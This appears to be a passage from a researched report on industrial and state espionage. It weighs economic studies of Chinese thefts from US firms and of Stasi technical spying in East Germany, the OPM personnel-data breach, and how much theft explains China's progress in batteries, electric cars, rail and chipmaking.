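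The check against failed thefts works well for the United States, whose exports did not decline in those cases, but it doesn't work for China. Chinese exports rose after failed thefts but not after successful ones, which taken literally would mean that stealing a technology made China worse at exporting it. Kao and Tadepalli come close to accepting this, arguing that the true effect on Chinese exports is probably more negative than the raw estimate. More likely, the comparison is a bad one, because only 26 of the Chinese attempts failed and about a third of the product categories in the failed group also appear in the successful group. The export data therefore provide very little evidence of how much China gained.

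Export data also don't capture what China gains by replacing imports with its own products. If China buys $1 billion of American pumps a year, and a Chinese company then steals the design and supplies the home market itself, American exports fall by $1 billion, Chinese exports stay at zero, and world exports fall by $1 billion. Kao and Tadepalli found this same pattern, and they concede in a footnote that replacing imports could be the main benefit to China. Five years after a theft, the victims' sales to China had fallen by about 60 percent, which fits this explanation.

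Import replacement can't be the whole explanation, because the victims' sales inside the United States also fell by about 60 percent. A Chinese rival that took those customers with goods made in China would have increased Chinese exports. Kao and Tadepalli found no measurable gain for other firms in the same industry, so there is no evidence that American competitors took the customers. Unless the customers stopped buying, someone else got the business, and Kao and Tadepalli can't identify who, which is a good reason to trust the direction of their estimates more than the size.

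The sample is also limited to thefts that someone detected and reported, which the economists say may not be typical. It pools hacking with theft by employees, who can bring tacit knowledge with them. A chemist who moves to a Chinese company with stolen formulas may do the victim far more harm than a hacker who copies the same formulas, so the 40 percent figure is not an estimate of the effect of hacking alone.

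### A complete register of stolen information

The records on the thief's side are much better for East Germany. The foreign intelligence service of its Ministry for State Security (the Stasi) logged the technical material its informants sent from the West. The database survived the state's collapse largely by luck. Glitz and Meyersson (2020) used it in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* to estimate how much the spying had helped East German industry.

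The register contains 189,725 items of scientific and technical information received between 1968 and 1989. A Stasi evaluator entered the date, source and some keywords for each item, then passed the material to state companies and research institutes that might want it. The number of items received peaked at 15,658 in 1988, the last full year before the Berlin Wall fell. The items came from 2,968 informants, many of them engineers or other mid-level employees of Western firms. Half of the informants delivered four items or fewer. The most productive, codenamed Froebel, worked at the East German embassy in Washington and delivered 5,344.

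To connect this material with the economy, the two economists assigned as many of the 2,000 most common keywords as they could to 16 industrial sectors. An item described as "microelectronics" went to electronics, and one described as both "chemistry" and "optoelectronics" went to both chemicals and electronics. They placed 151,627 items this way. A simple count gives equal weight to a sales brochure and a complete manufacturing process, but the register includes material that turned out to be useless, which lists of famous spy cases leave out.

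### Total factor productivity and the value of the spying

Having counted the items, the economists needed a measure of how good each industry was at its work. They used total factor productivity, which is the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital don't explain. A standard way to write it is:

*Y* = *A* × *K*⁰·³³ × *L*⁰·⁶⁷

Here *Y* is output, *K* is capital such as machines and buildings, *L* is labour, and *A* is total factor productivity. If a West German factory makes 1,000 radios a week and an East German factory with the same number of workers and equally valuable machines makes 400, the eastern factory's total factor productivity is 40 percent of the western one's. Doubling the eastern factory's machines would raise its output by about 26 percent, to 504 radios, without changing its total factor productivity. Any radios beyond 504 would reflect better methods, designs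 or management.

Technical knowledge affects *A*, but so do many other things, including idle workers and late deliveries. A smaller productivity gap is therefore only a rough sign of a smaller technology gap.

The main regression asks whether the productivity gap in a sector shrank after the Stasi had received a lot of information about it:

change in the gap over the next three years = −0.052 × (items received in the past three years per million euros of output) + other influences

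The gap is the logarithm of the ratio of West German to East German productivity. The other influences include the difference in patenting between the two countries, which stands in for their own research, and the initial gap, since countries further behind often catch up faster. The model also accounts for long-run trends specific to each sector and shocks specific to each year.

ITIF's *Cold War Productivity Gap Between East and West Germany Would Have Been* (2022) translates the result into a 7.3-percentage-point reduction in the productivity gap for each standard deviation of extra information. A standard deviation, or typical amount of variation, is about 1.4 items per million euros of output here. For a sector with an output of €1 billion, that is 1,400 extra items over three years. If the West had been 2.5 times as productive in that sector, it would have been about 2.3 times as productive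 three years later.

Glitz and Meyersson estimate that if no information had arrived, East German productivity as a share of West German productivity would have been 13.3 percent lower by the end of the Cold War. In the radio example, the eastern factory makes 400 radios with the help of espionage. Without it, the factory would have made 13.3 percent fewer, or about 347. Spying therefore raised output from 347 to 400, an increase of about 15 percent, which is the figure the American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) reports.

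These percentages can make espionage's effect on the gap sound bigger than it was. Without espionage, the eastern factory would have been 653 radios behind the western one, and with espionage it was still 600 behind. In this example, two decades of intensive spying closed about 8 percent of the gap. The 40 percent starting point is invented, but if East Germany was further behind than that, espionage closed a smaller share.

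The estimate is very large, however, compared with East Germany's own progress. Glitz and Meyersson's online appendix gives growth figures for each sector, and their simple average is about 1.3 percent a year, or roughly 27 percent over 19 years. If spying contributed 15 percent, it accounted for about half of all East German productivity growth, or more. The estimate therefore needs strong evidence, although an economy cut off from Western technology might conceivably have depended on its spies to that extent.

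The most obvious objection is that the Stasi did not choose its targets at random. The American Economic Association reproduces a chart showing East German computer production rising with Stasi reports on microprocessors. A government that decides to build more computers will expand both its factories and its spying, so the two would rise together even if the reports did nothing to increase production.

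To get around this, the economists looked for changes in the flow of information that did not reflect new priorities. In one test, they used only the flow predicted from informants already in place in 1970. In another, they used the drop in information when productive informants stopped reporting, for instance because they retired or lost their jobs. Both methods gave larger effects than the main regression. The economists also checked the gap between West Germany and 18 other developed countries. Those countries had no access to the Stasi's files and, as expected, the amount of information the Stasi received made no clear difference to the gap.

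Sixteen sectors are a small sample, though, so the usual statistical tests can make the results look too certain. Under a test designed for small samples, a result as strong as the main one would arise by chance only about 1 percent of the time if spying had no effect. The figure is about 15 percent for the two alternative methods. When Glitz and Meyersson measured changes over five years instead of three, the effect was about a third smaller and could easily have been due to chance. Altogether, this is fairly good evidence that espionage helped East German industry, but the estimate of 13.3 percent could be far off.

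Glitz and Meyersson also found that a relatively small number of high-quality items produced most of the benefit. The benefit was larger in sectors where East Germany was already close to West Germany, as one would expect if firms need skill to use what they receive.

Claims about the financial return are less reliable. The American Economic Association puts it at roughly €10 billion a year. ITIF's *Industrial Espionage Reduced Productivity Gap Between East and* (2020), which summarises an early version of the research, mentions a return of more than 500 to 1 on a programme costing €11 million. But €11 million is only about €42,000 for each of the 260 full-time staff in the Stasi's technology branch. It can't include what East German companies spent on the engineers and equipment that turned the information into products, which was probably much more than the cost of the spying.

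### East German research and the megabit chip

Stolen technology can also replace a country's own research. East German companies later applied for fewer patents where the Stasi had delivered more information. The online appendix puts the effect at 0.14 fewer applications per million euros of output for each additional item of information per million euros, a large drop compared with the average of 0.31. This result holds up better in the statistical tests than most of the study's secondary results.

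Fewer patents might mean that managers cut research because spying was cheaper, or that engineers who were busy copying an IBM computer worked as hard as before but had nothing new to patent. The difference has little effect on productivity in the short run. It matters more once a country has caught up and has nothing left to copy, because its engineers then need practice at inventing things.

The historian Kristie Macrakis judged the Stasi's technical espionage a failure. She argued that the secrecy it required harmed science, which depends on open discussion, and that East German innovation suffered as the state put more and more resources into theft. The economists Glitz and Meyersson agree that espionage displaced domestic research, but they consider the programme a success because productivity rose overall. Macrakis's verdict, which was largely about high technology, is easier to defend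 in electronics.

Electronics was the Stasi's priority. About two-thirds of the items the economists could assign to a sector concerned computers and electronics. By 1970 East German experts had acquired and taken apart more than a dozen Western computers, including an IBM 360, and by 1973 the state company Robotron was building 80 to 100 machines a year. The optics company Carl Zeiss Jena, which also worked on microchips, had a Stasi branch office on its premises. Between 1977 and 1989 it received stolen material valued at more than 8 million West German marks.

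The best-documented order concerns the one-megabit memory chip. In November 1986 Wolfgang Biermann, the head of Zeiss, formally asked the Stasi for documents and samples. An informant codenamed Zelter delivered information on how to manufacture highly integrated circuits in May 1988 and a memory chip in June. Another, codenamed Joker, supplied the technology for the megabit chip on 3 September. Later that month Zeiss presented its own first samples to the East German leader, Erich Honecker. But Japanese companies were already mass-producing such chips, and East Germany had still not done so when it ceased to exist in 1990.

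The spies received precise requests and fulfilled them, and the recipients were trained engineers with full state support. But the engineers had trouble manufacturing the chips. A chip factory needs extremely clean rooms, pure chemicals and accurate machines for printing the circuits, and the West's trade embargo restricted many of these. Engineers can learn from a sample chip what they have to make, but not why nine out of ten of their own chips fail.

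The sector figures are consistent with this. In electronics, West German productivity rose by about 8 percent every three years and East German productivity by less than 5 percent, so the industry that received the most stolen information still fell further behind. Glitz and Meyersson estimated in the 2017 version of their paper that West German electronics was 5.2 times as productive as East German electronics in 1989, and that the ratio would have been 6.6 without espionage.

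The economists found that spying helped most where East Germany was close behind, so the Stasi may have been wrong to make electronics its main target. Electronics was among the sectors where East Germany was furthest behind, and the same effort might have achieved more in machine building, where the gap was smaller. Most of the East German electronics industry collapsed after German unification because it could not compete with imports. The engineers' skills were more valuable than their products, and Siemens and the American chipmaker AMD both built large chip plants in Dresden in the 1990s.

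### Why one study finds a gain and the other does not

The results for East Germany and China look contradictory, but the two studies measured different things.

| | Glitz and Meyersson | Kao and Tadepalli |
|---|---|---|
| Thief | East Germany | Mostly China |
| Who took the secrets | Human informants | Employees and hackers |
| Source of the data | The spies' own register | Cases that became public |
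| Effect on the victims | No clear effect on West German productivity | Revenue about 40 percent lower after five years |
| Measure of the thief's gain | Productivity in each sector | Exports of each product |
| Thief's gain | East-to-West productivity ratio 13.3 percent lower without espionage | No visible rise in exports |

The East German study found that spying benefited East Germany and did its victims little harm. The American study found heavy losses for the victims, but nobody has been able to find China's gain. The victims' losses differed because they faced different levels of competition. East German computers were too poor to take customers from IBM or Siemens, so the spying could help East Germany without hurting West German firms. Chinese companies compete with American ones all over the world, so even a modest improvement in a Chinese product can take many sales from an American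 firm.

The difference between the two studies' findings on the thief's gain depends heavily on what the researchers measured. A factory that uses a stolen process to supply its own country more cheaply becomes more productive, but it may not export anything. When Glitz and Meyersson looked at exports, as the other study does, they couldn't demonstrate a gain for East Germany either. Their main estimate was positive but could well have been due to chance, and one of the alternative methods gave a figure close to zero. Since export data did not clearly show a gain from one of the most thorough espionage programmes on record, their failure to show a Chinese gain is weak evidence that there was none.

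Nobody could repeat the East German study for China without a list of what Chinese agencies stole and which companies received it. Public cases are a poor substitute because an industry with no known thefts may have had many undetected ones. Misclassifying such industries makes the difference between industries with and without thefts look smaller than it was, which tends to hide any effect of the thefts.

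Applying the East German percentage to China would also be a mistake. The Barcelona School of Economics' *The benefits of industrial espionage* reports that the economists cited the planned economy, the trade embargo and the change in spying technology as reasons for caution. They still thought stolen information might raise productivity in much the same way in countries with strong central governments, such as China and Russia.

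Human agents probably made each East German item more valuable than the average hacked file. A Stasi informant who worked as an engineer at Texas Instruments could tell which documents mattered and answer follow-up questions from the factory that had requested them. A hacker can take more in one night than such an informant could photograph in a career, but much of it will be useless to the recipient. Since a few good items produced most of the East German benefit, the extra volume may have been worth less to China than it seems.

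Chinese companies had foreign-trained engineers, modern machines and suppliers worldwide, so they should have been able to learn from a stolen file more easily than East German companies could. But they needed the file less, because a Chinese company in 2010 could usually get the same knowledge legally, while an East German one often couldn't. Theft is worth most to a country that has skilled engineers but can't buy what they need. In advanced chipmaking, China has moved closer to that position since 2022, when the United States sharply tightened its export controls.

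## What did China gain from the OPM breach?

The breach of the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) did not close a technology gap, because the hackers copied information about people rather than technical designs. This makes it a useful comparison with the F-35 and company cases, where obtaining the files was often easier than using them. But most of the evidence that China benefited from the breach comes from anonymous officials, and some of the best-known stories about it have dates that don't quite fit.

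### What the intruders copied

OPM handles hiring for the federal government and, at the time, ran background checks on people who needed access to secrets. The intruders took the personnel records of 4.2 million current and former employees and background-investigation records on 21.5 million people. The larger group was made up of 19.7 million applicants and 1.8 million others, mostly their spouses or partners, according to Defense One's *Second OPM Hack Stole Data of 21.5M People, Including Biometric* (2015). About 3.6 million people were in both groups, so the thefts affected roughly 22 million people. In September 2015, OPM raised its count of people whose fingerprints were stolen from 1.1 million to 5.6 million, after finding archived records it had not analysed before (OPM, 2015).

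The House Oversight Committee's *Timeline of Key Events* (2016) dates the first known intrusion to July 2012. In March 2014 OPM learned of a breach that a third party had identified. Its staff watched the intruder for two months to learn more, while the intruder copied documents describing the systems that held the background files. OPM shut this intruder out on 27 May but missed another, who had logged in on 7 May with a contractor's credentials and kept access for about eleven months. The second intruder took the background files in July and August 2014, the personnel records in December and the fingerprints the following March. OPM found out in April 2015, after noticing suspicious traffic to a web domain registered to "Steve Rogers", Captain America's real name.

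OPM kept such poor logs that the United States will never know for certain everything the hackers took, according to a report by the committee's Republican staff quoted in Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012* (2016). The figure of 21.5 million is therefore the US government's assessment of the damage, and nobody outside China knows how many complete files China received.

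Applicants for a security clearance fill in Standard Form 86, a questionnaire about their homes, schools, jobs, relatives, acquaintances, finances and any criminal history. According to ODNI's *Cyber Aware Case Study*, a training document from the office that oversees American intelligence, the background files also reveal whether an applicant has sought help for a mental health condition, used illegal drugs, abused alcohol or had money problems. Some files contain notes from investigators' interviews.

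A spy agency that wants to recruit an official normally has to find out who is in debt, who has a secret and who has family within its reach. The security clearance form collects all of this in one place. Joel Brenner, who had argued against Lindsay that thieves can use some stolen information with little effort to absorb it, called the OPM files a "gold mine for a foreign intelligence service". The files also contain many examples of what American investigators look for, which could help a foreign agency prepare its own applicants for sensitive American jobs.

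### Who did it, and why Washington called it ordinary espionage

In June 2015, James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, called China the "leading suspect" in the breach (Garamone, *OPM computer attack highlights bigger issue*, 2015). The Obama administration decided not to accuse China formally. Officials told The Washington Post that an accusation might expose how American agencies knew (SBS, *US avoids blaming China in data theft seen as fair game*). Clapper told a hearing that attribution meant establishing where an intrusion came from, who was at the keyboard and who gave the order, and that officials' confidence differed between the three (Senate Armed Services Committee, *United States Cybersecurity Policy and Threats*, 2016).

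Fortune (2015) reported that China's state news agency, Xinhua, described the breach in December 2015 as a crime with no state involvement but offered no motive. The American government later blamed China more directly. In February 2020, Attorney General William Barr listed the OPM theft among China's, along with intrusions at the health insurer Anthem and the hotel company Marriott (*Attorney General William P. Barr Announces Indictment of Four Members*). He offered no evidence about those three because he was announcing charges over a fourth theft, from the credit bureau Equifax. American officials have consistently blamed China but have not published the evidence that convinced them.

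Washington also held back partly because of its own spying. It maintained that states may spy on one another but should not steal for their companies, and it had charged the Chinese army officers accused of hacking Westinghouse under that rule. The OPM hackers, however, had taken government records of interest to spies. Michael Hayden, a former head of the CIA and the NSA, said that he would have done the same to China "in a heartbeat". The pledge that Obama and Xi made in September 2015 covered only commercial theft, and Clapper told senators that he didn't believe the two countries had agreed to stop spying on each other. There was also a practical worry that if American prosecutors charged Chinese intelligence officers for this kind of work, China might charge NSA staff in return.

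Senator John McCain called it "astounding" that Clapper answered a question about punishing such thefts with a proverb about people in glass houses. Robert Knake, a former White House cyber official, made the better objection that a captured Cold War spy faced prison or expulsion, whereas a hacker can copy far more from a desk at home at almost no risk. The old rules of espionage may have been tolerable partly because no spy then could steal 22 million people's records.

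In 2020, Barr said that the United States does not normally charge foreign military or intelligence officers abroad, but he justified an exception for the Equifax hackers because they had stolen civilians' data indiscriminately. Prosecutors also accused them of stealing trade secrets, including the design of the company's databases. But the OPM files also covered many civilians, including the 1.8 million people who had never applied for a clearance.

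### How personnel files can expose a spy

CIA officers in an embassy often pose as diplomats. OPM held background checks on real State Department employees but not on undercover CIA officers, according to Washington Examiner's *OPM breach forces CIA agents out of Beijing* (2015). China could therefore compare the embassy's staff list with the stolen files and look closely at anyone missing from them. A missing file only suggests that someone is a CIA officer, since the hackers may have failed to copy it, or the person may work for another agency that does its own checks.

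China could compare the OPM files with other records, including hotel records, which show where people stayed, and credit records, which show what they owe. The OPM and Equifax files both contained Social Security numbers, so a simple program could join them with few errors. Matching these files to foreign flight records is harder because the program has to rely on names and birth dates. In August 2015, *China and Russia are Using Hacked Data to Target US Spies* (Bennett and Hennigan, 2015) reported that foreign services were combining clearance applications with airline records and medical insurance forms. Infosecurity Magazine's *Foreign Spooks Use Hacked US Data to Root Out Spies* lists Anthem and United Airlines among the sources of this data.

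An example with invented figures shows why a second dataset helps so much. Suppose a million foreigners enter a country in a year, and 100 of them are undercover officers. A program that compares their travel with stolen personnel files flags 90 of the officers but also, by mistake, one in every thousand ordinary travellers. Its list has about 1,090 names, and only 8 percent are officers. Now suppose checking hotel records correctly clears nine-tenths of the ordinary travellers on the list and wrongly clears a tenth of the officers. About 181 people remain, 81 of them officers, and a large surveillance service could follow nearly all of them. The improvement would be smaller if the same innocent people looked suspicious in both datasets, as a real diplomat with odd travel habits might.

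### The evidence that China used the files

Officials speaking on the record in 2015 seemed to disagree about whether stolen data had been used. William Evanina, the top American counterintelligence official, said in August that adversaries had "absolutely" used it against American operatives, according to Washington Examiner's *Russia, China ‘aggressively’ identifying U.S. operatives* (2015). On 10 September Clapper told a House panel that there had so far been no sign of "nefarious" use, as DW's *After cyber-hack, US fears for spies' security* (2015) reported. They may have been answering different questions, because Evanina was discussing several hacked databases together and Clapper was discussing OPM. Evanina also declined to say which countries he meant, according to the interview text reposted by the blog Hacker Samurai (2015). The officials who named China and Russia were anonymous,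 and two of them said that foreign services had compromised a clandestine network of American engineers and scientists.

Later that September, anonymous officials disclosed that the CIA had withdrawn a number of officers from the embassy in Beijing. They called the withdrawal a precaution, according to HeraldNet's *CIA pulled officers from Beijing after breach of federal personnel records*, so it shows that the CIA thought China could identify its officers, but not that China had done so. Either way, China gained because it had fewer American spies in its capital without having to catch any. CNN's *Data breach causes U.S. to pull spies from China* (2015) reported that the CIA was trying to fill the gap with technical spying.

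*China Used Stolen Data to Expose CIA Operatives in Africa and Europe* (Zach Dorfman, Foreign Policy, 2020) cites three former officials who said that from around 2013 Chinese intelligence was quickly identifying undercover CIA officers who flew into African and European countries, in some cases as soon as they cleared passport control. CIA officials thought China had probably combined stolen travel, health and personnel data.

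On the House committee's timeline, nobody copied the OPM background files until July 2014, too late to explain the first of these cases. An earlier theft is possible, because the logs were so poor and a former counterintelligence executive told Dorfman that American officials had known of an initial OPM hack in 2012. But two former CIA officials said that by about 2010 China's security services had also built databases of flights and passenger lists for catching spies, and former intelligence officials said that China had hacked biometric data from Bangkok's international airport. The OPM files more likely improved a system that was already exposing CIA officers.

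Douglas Wise, a former deputy director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told Dorfman that American agencies had changed how they screened applicants, in case China used the files to prepare better infiltrators. Duyane Norman, a former senior CIA official, was less alarmed. He said that the breach had confirmed threats the agency already knew about, and that good technique protected its sources more than a cover identity did.

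The evidence of use is weaker still for Equifax. Barr said that such data could help China put together "intelligence targeting packages". But the FBI's deputy director, David Bowdich, said when he announced the charges that there was no indication anyone had used the Equifax data, including against officials, according to NHPR's *Chinese Hackers Charged In Alleged Cyber-Theft Of 145 Million Americans' Data* (2020). His statement is not very reassuring, because an agency can compare two lists on its own computers without leaving anything for the FBI to find. The Equifax theft took place in 2017, however, so it could not have contributed to the exposures that officials described in 2013 and 2015.

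Evanina later told the Senate that China had stolen all the personal data of an estimated 80 percent of American adults, according to the Washington Examiner's *China has stolen enough data to compile a ‘dossier’ on every American*. This is hard to believe literally, and it measures how much data China took rather than how useful the data is. China's spies gain from data on the small number of those adults who know secrets or work under cover.

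### The CIA's lost informants

China's best-known success against the CIA came before the OPM thefts and has other explanations. From late 2010 to about 2012, Chinese authorities destroyed the agency's network of informants in China. The New York Times reported in 2017 that more than a dozen informants had been killed or imprisoned, according to Protothema's *Killing C.I.A. informants, China crippled U.S. spying operations*. Foreign Policy's *Botched CIA Communications System Helped Blow Cover of Chinese Agents* (2018) put the number executed in the dozens.

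American investigators argued bitterly over whether a traitor in the CIA had exposed the informants or China had broken into the system they used to contact the agency. Dorfman later blamed a flaw in that system, which Iran had found first and probably shared with China. A traitor may also have contributed. The OPM hackers probably did not expose the informants, because their first known access was in July 2012, after the informant network had collapsed. Chinese informants also had no reason to fill in American clearance forms.

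The earlier losses may instead help explain the later thefts. According to Dorfman, discovering that the CIA had recruited so many officials gave Beijing a reason to go after larger and riskier targets and to build the ability to process what it stole. A former senior NSA official told him that in this period Chinese agencies went from only stealing large datasets to searching them quickly, and that China was placing intelligence facilities next to language and data-processing centres.

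### Why the files were useful as soon as China had them

A spy agency needs some skill to exploit personnel records. It has to translate them, cope with misspelled names and know which oddities in a career suggest a cover story. But these are ordinary skills for a large intelligence service, and China seems to have had them before it obtained the OPM files. The equipment is also cheap. If each background file took up a megabyte, all 21.5 million would fit on a few ordinary hard drives. The difficulties that slow the use of stolen industrial technology hardly arise, since a list of an official's debts is as informative in Beijing as in Washington. Few other stolen files need so little else to be useful, though a trained AI model's weights also work as copied for anyone with suitable computers.

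Personal data can also stay useful for decades. Clapper called the theft "a gift that's going to keep on giving for years", and Hayden said the data would remain valuable until the people in it "age off". A clerk who was 25 in 2014 may be running an agency in 2040, with the same fingerprints and siblings. The Pentagon can rewrite the F-35's software once it knows that an enemy has seen it, but it has no comparable remedy for stolen fingerprints. Federal experts believed in 2015 that stolen fingerprints could be misused only in limited ways, though OPM warned that this might change as technology evolved.

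Other parts of the files go out of date faster, because people pay off debts, divorce and change jobs. Looking for embassy staff whose names are missing from the files also becomes less reliable every year, because the stolen records stop in 2015 at the latest. Diplomats who joined the State Department after that are missing too, so by 2026 the comparison would wrongly mark many real diplomats at an embassy as possible spies. China would have to steal newer records to keep using this method.

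## How much of China's catch-up does theft explain?

China leads the world in several industries where investigators have found little important theft, yet it still trails in advanced chipmaking, where it has combined espionage with recruitment for more than twenty years. So more theft doesn't reliably mean faster catch-up. But the comparison is imperfect, because a government has the most reason to steal where its own engineers are furthest behind.

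It is also hard to say what share of any success came from theft. Suppose a company would need 20 years to develop a machine alone, 18 with stolen drawings, 14 with engineers hired from the leading foreign company, and 9 with both. The drawings save two years without the engineers and five with them, so theft could reasonably be credited with either two or five of the 11 years saved in total.

### The size of the other causes

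China's spending on research and development grew from 0.9 percent of its economy in 2000 to about 2.7 percent in 2024, or roughly 3.6 trillion yuan ($500 billion) by official figures. *Does Technology Transfer from the US to China harm American firms*, a University of Washington working paper by Menaldo and Wittstock, puts China's share of the world total at 24 percent in 2017. Research spending is only partly a rival explanation to theft, because some of it pays engineers to take foreign products apart and some presumably pays for learning to use stolen files.

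The supply of engineers grew too. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology projected in 2021 that Chinese universities would soon award about 77,000 science and engineering doctorates a year, compared with about 40,000 in the United States. More than 250,000 Chinese students were also studying at American universities in 2024. The Chinese government recruits experts from abroad as well. ITIF describes a 2006 project to recruit 1,000 foreign experts from the world's top 100 universities and research institutes, and the larger Thousand Talents Program, which began in 2008. American prosecutors have charged some participants with stealing secrets, but Menaldo and Wittstock cite research by Zweig and Kang that found few actual thefts.

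China has bought a great deal of technology openly. It pays foreigners more than $40 billion a year for the use of intellectual property, though this includes brands and films. A licence often comes with the seller's engineers, who can explain what the documents leave out. Menaldo and Wittstock report that when Spain industrialised in the 1960s, technical assistance averaged a tenth of total project costs at the firms studied. China has also bought components. Brazil notes that a Chinese military university built the Tianhe-1 supercomputer of 2009–2010 with 6,144 Intel processors and 5,120 AMD graphics chips.

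Subsidies are harder to measure because they include cheap land and loans as well as cash. Researchers at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2025 that China's industrial policy costs about 4 percent of its economic output each year. Scott Kennedy of CSIS estimated that government support for electric cars alone totaled $231 billion between 2009 and 2023, much of it in tax breaks and rebates for buyers.

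Subsidies and a huge home market also give manufacturers practice. The cost of a solar panel has typically fallen by about a fifth each time the industry's cumulative output doubled. At that rate, ten doublings cut a $100 cost to about $11. Stolen production data might let a company skip one or two doublings, but only if the victim is ahead.

### Industries where China leads or is level

The table compares eight industries. The last column concerns public evidence only, so "weak" does not mean that nobody stole anything.

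| Industry | China's position in late 2026 | Main sources of its technology | Evidence that theft mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batteries | Leads | Licences, published research, demanding customers | Weak |
| Electric cars | Leads in output | Batteries, subsidies, fierce competition | Weak |
| Solar panels | Dominates | Training abroad, bought machinery | Disputed |
| High-speed rail | Largest network | Licences tied to market access | Weak, but quarrels over licences |
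| Small drones | Dominates | Electronics suppliers, own design | Weak |
| Etching and deposition tools for chips | Strong | Returning engineers, home demand | Lawsuits against former employees |
| Leading-edge chips | Trails | Hired engineers, foreign machines | Moderate, mostly involving employees |
| Lithography machines | Far behind | Hired engineers, salvaged parts | Moderate, mostly involving employees |

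China's early breakthrough in batteries began with a licence. Around 1999, Robin Zeng, who later founded the battery maker CATL, licensed a lithium battery design from Bell Labs in the United States. The batteries swelled after repeated charging, and his engineers fixed this by changing the electrolyte. BMW, an early customer for CATL's car batteries, gave the company hundreds of pages of technical requirements. The cheap iron-based chemistry in many Chinese electric cars came from American research published in the 1990s. CATL and its rival BYD now make more than half of the world's electric-car batteries.

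Thieves have targeted battery technology too. In 2024 Klaus Pflugbeil, a Canadian living in China, pleaded guilty to conspiring to sell Tesla's secrets about battery production. He had learned them as an employee of a company that Tesla later bought. But he and his partner started their business around 2020, when China's CATL was already the world's largest maker of car batteries, so their business can't explain China's lead in batteries.

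Electric cars show the limits of forced technology transfer. For decades China made foreign carmakers form joint ventures with local companies. Those ventures trained many workers and suppliers, but the state-owned partners stayed dependent on foreign designs for petrol cars. BYD, which began as a battery maker, did much better. Electric cars don't need the petrol engines and gearboxes that Chinese companies had long struggled to make. The best-known American theft cases in this industry concern self-driving technology, so they don't explain why Chinese electric cars are cheap. In one of them, Xiaolang Zhang, a former Apple engineer, pleaded guilty in 2022.

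Shi Zhengrong studied solar power in Australia under Martin Green, a leading researcher, then founded the panel maker Suntech in China in 2001. Chinese companies bought machinery from Germany, Switzerland and the United States, and many of their first customers bought panels with German subsidies. China was already the largest producer when hackers broke into SolarWorld in 2012, so the theft did not create that lead. The stolen data may have helped some Chinese firms adopt a better cell sooner, as SolarWorld alleged.

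In high-speed rail, the Chinese government used its power as the only large buyer to obtain foreign technology. From 2004 its railway ministry awarded contracts to Kawasaki, Alstom, Bombardier and later Siemens on condition that they share technology with Chinese manufacturers. Kawasaki objected when China presented trains derived from its design as Chinese inventions, and Chinese engineers replied that they had improved the trains substantially. The dispute was over how far the licence extended. China did not need hacking to get the designs, because the contracts provided them. China's high-speed network is now about 50,000 kilometres long, longer than the rest of the world's combined.

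The drone maker DJI had little to steal, because no foreign company was far ahead in cheap consumer drones. Its founder, Frank Wang, worked on flight controls as a student in Hong Kong. He then set up the company in Shenzhen, where suppliers to phone makers could provide cameras, batteries and radio chips.

The comparison might look different for less famous, low-research industries, where Kao and Tadepalli found the largest losses. In 2014 an American jury convicted Walter Liew of selling DuPont's method of making titanium dioxide, the white pigment in paint, to Chinese state-owned companies. He had relied on former DuPont engineers. A stolen pigment process may have been more useful to its recipient than a much larger theft from a solar company, though the gains would be less visible.

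### What blocks China in leading-edge chips

A chip factory prints circuits onto silicon with light, and a shorter wavelength can print finer patterns. The best machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 for the deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines that China can still buy. ASML told Reuters that it had never sold an EUV machine to a customer in China. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC therefore prints its finest layers in several passes with DUV machines. Each extra pass takes time and must line up almost perfectly with the previous one.

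SMIC made 7-nanometre-class chips for a Huawei phone in 2023, about five years after its Taiwanese rival TSMC began mass-producing chips of that class. Liang Mong-song, one of SMIC's chief executives, had been a senior researcher at TSMC. His experience helped SMIC get more from its old machines but didn't give it access to newer ones.

Potkin's *How China built its 'Manhattan Project' to rival the West* reports that Chinese engineers in Shenzhen finished a prototype of China's own EUV machine in early 2025. It fills nearly a whole factory floor, whereas ASML's most advanced machines are about the size of a school bus. By December 2025 it could produce EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

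Potkin's sources thought that reverse-engineering ASML's machines to build the prototype would have been nearly impossible without former ASML engineers. Some of these engineers were recently retired Chinese-born specialists who worked under false names. A recruitment drive that began in 2019 offered semiconductor experts signing bonuses starting at $420,000 to $700,000, very little compared with the billions of euros ASML spent developing EUV. About 100 recent graduates take lithography parts apart and reassemble them while cameras film their desks. Besides the salvaged ASML parts, the project uses export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon, so it combines hiring, smuggling and reverse engineering. Potkin did not describe any contribution from hacked files.

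The recruits have not solved the mirror problem. Glass absorbs EUV light, so the machine steers it with mirrors, and even excellent ones reflect only about 70 percent of it. After ten mirrors, less than 3 percent of the light remains. If each mirror reflected 65 percent instead, about half as much would remain. ASML buys its mirrors from the German company Zeiss, which takes months to make them. A former ASML engineer can probably explain what the mirrors have to do, but not how Zeiss polishes them. The Chinese institute that got the prototype's optics working still had much to refine.

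The light source is another obstacle. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reports that the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex unveiled a 15-watt source in October that it says is 90 percent Chinese-made. The source needs three to five more years of work before mass production. ASML's production machines have used sources of 250 watts or more. Other things being equal, a 15-watt source would take about 17 times as long as a 250-watt one to print the same layer.

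Experts interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can develop a viable EUV machine within a decade. This is compatible with the more optimistic dates from Shenzhen, because making one working chip is much easier than making thousands of wafers cheaply. ASML took 18 years to go from its first prototype in 2001 to commercially available chips in 2019. China should need less time, since it knows that the approach works and has old machines to study. But Ahn Jin-ho, a South Korean EUV specialist, noted that China had claimed to have a less advanced lithography machine years earlier, and that he had yet to hear of its use in mass production.

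China has since made some progress with these simpler machines. Potkin reported in July 2026, in *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools*, that a state-owned company in Shanghai had begun producing them, with about five planned for 2026 and 20 for 2027. A source told her that the machines needed more testing and were far from matching ASML's. Chinese chipmakers still accounted for about 16 percent of ASML's sales in the first half of 2026.

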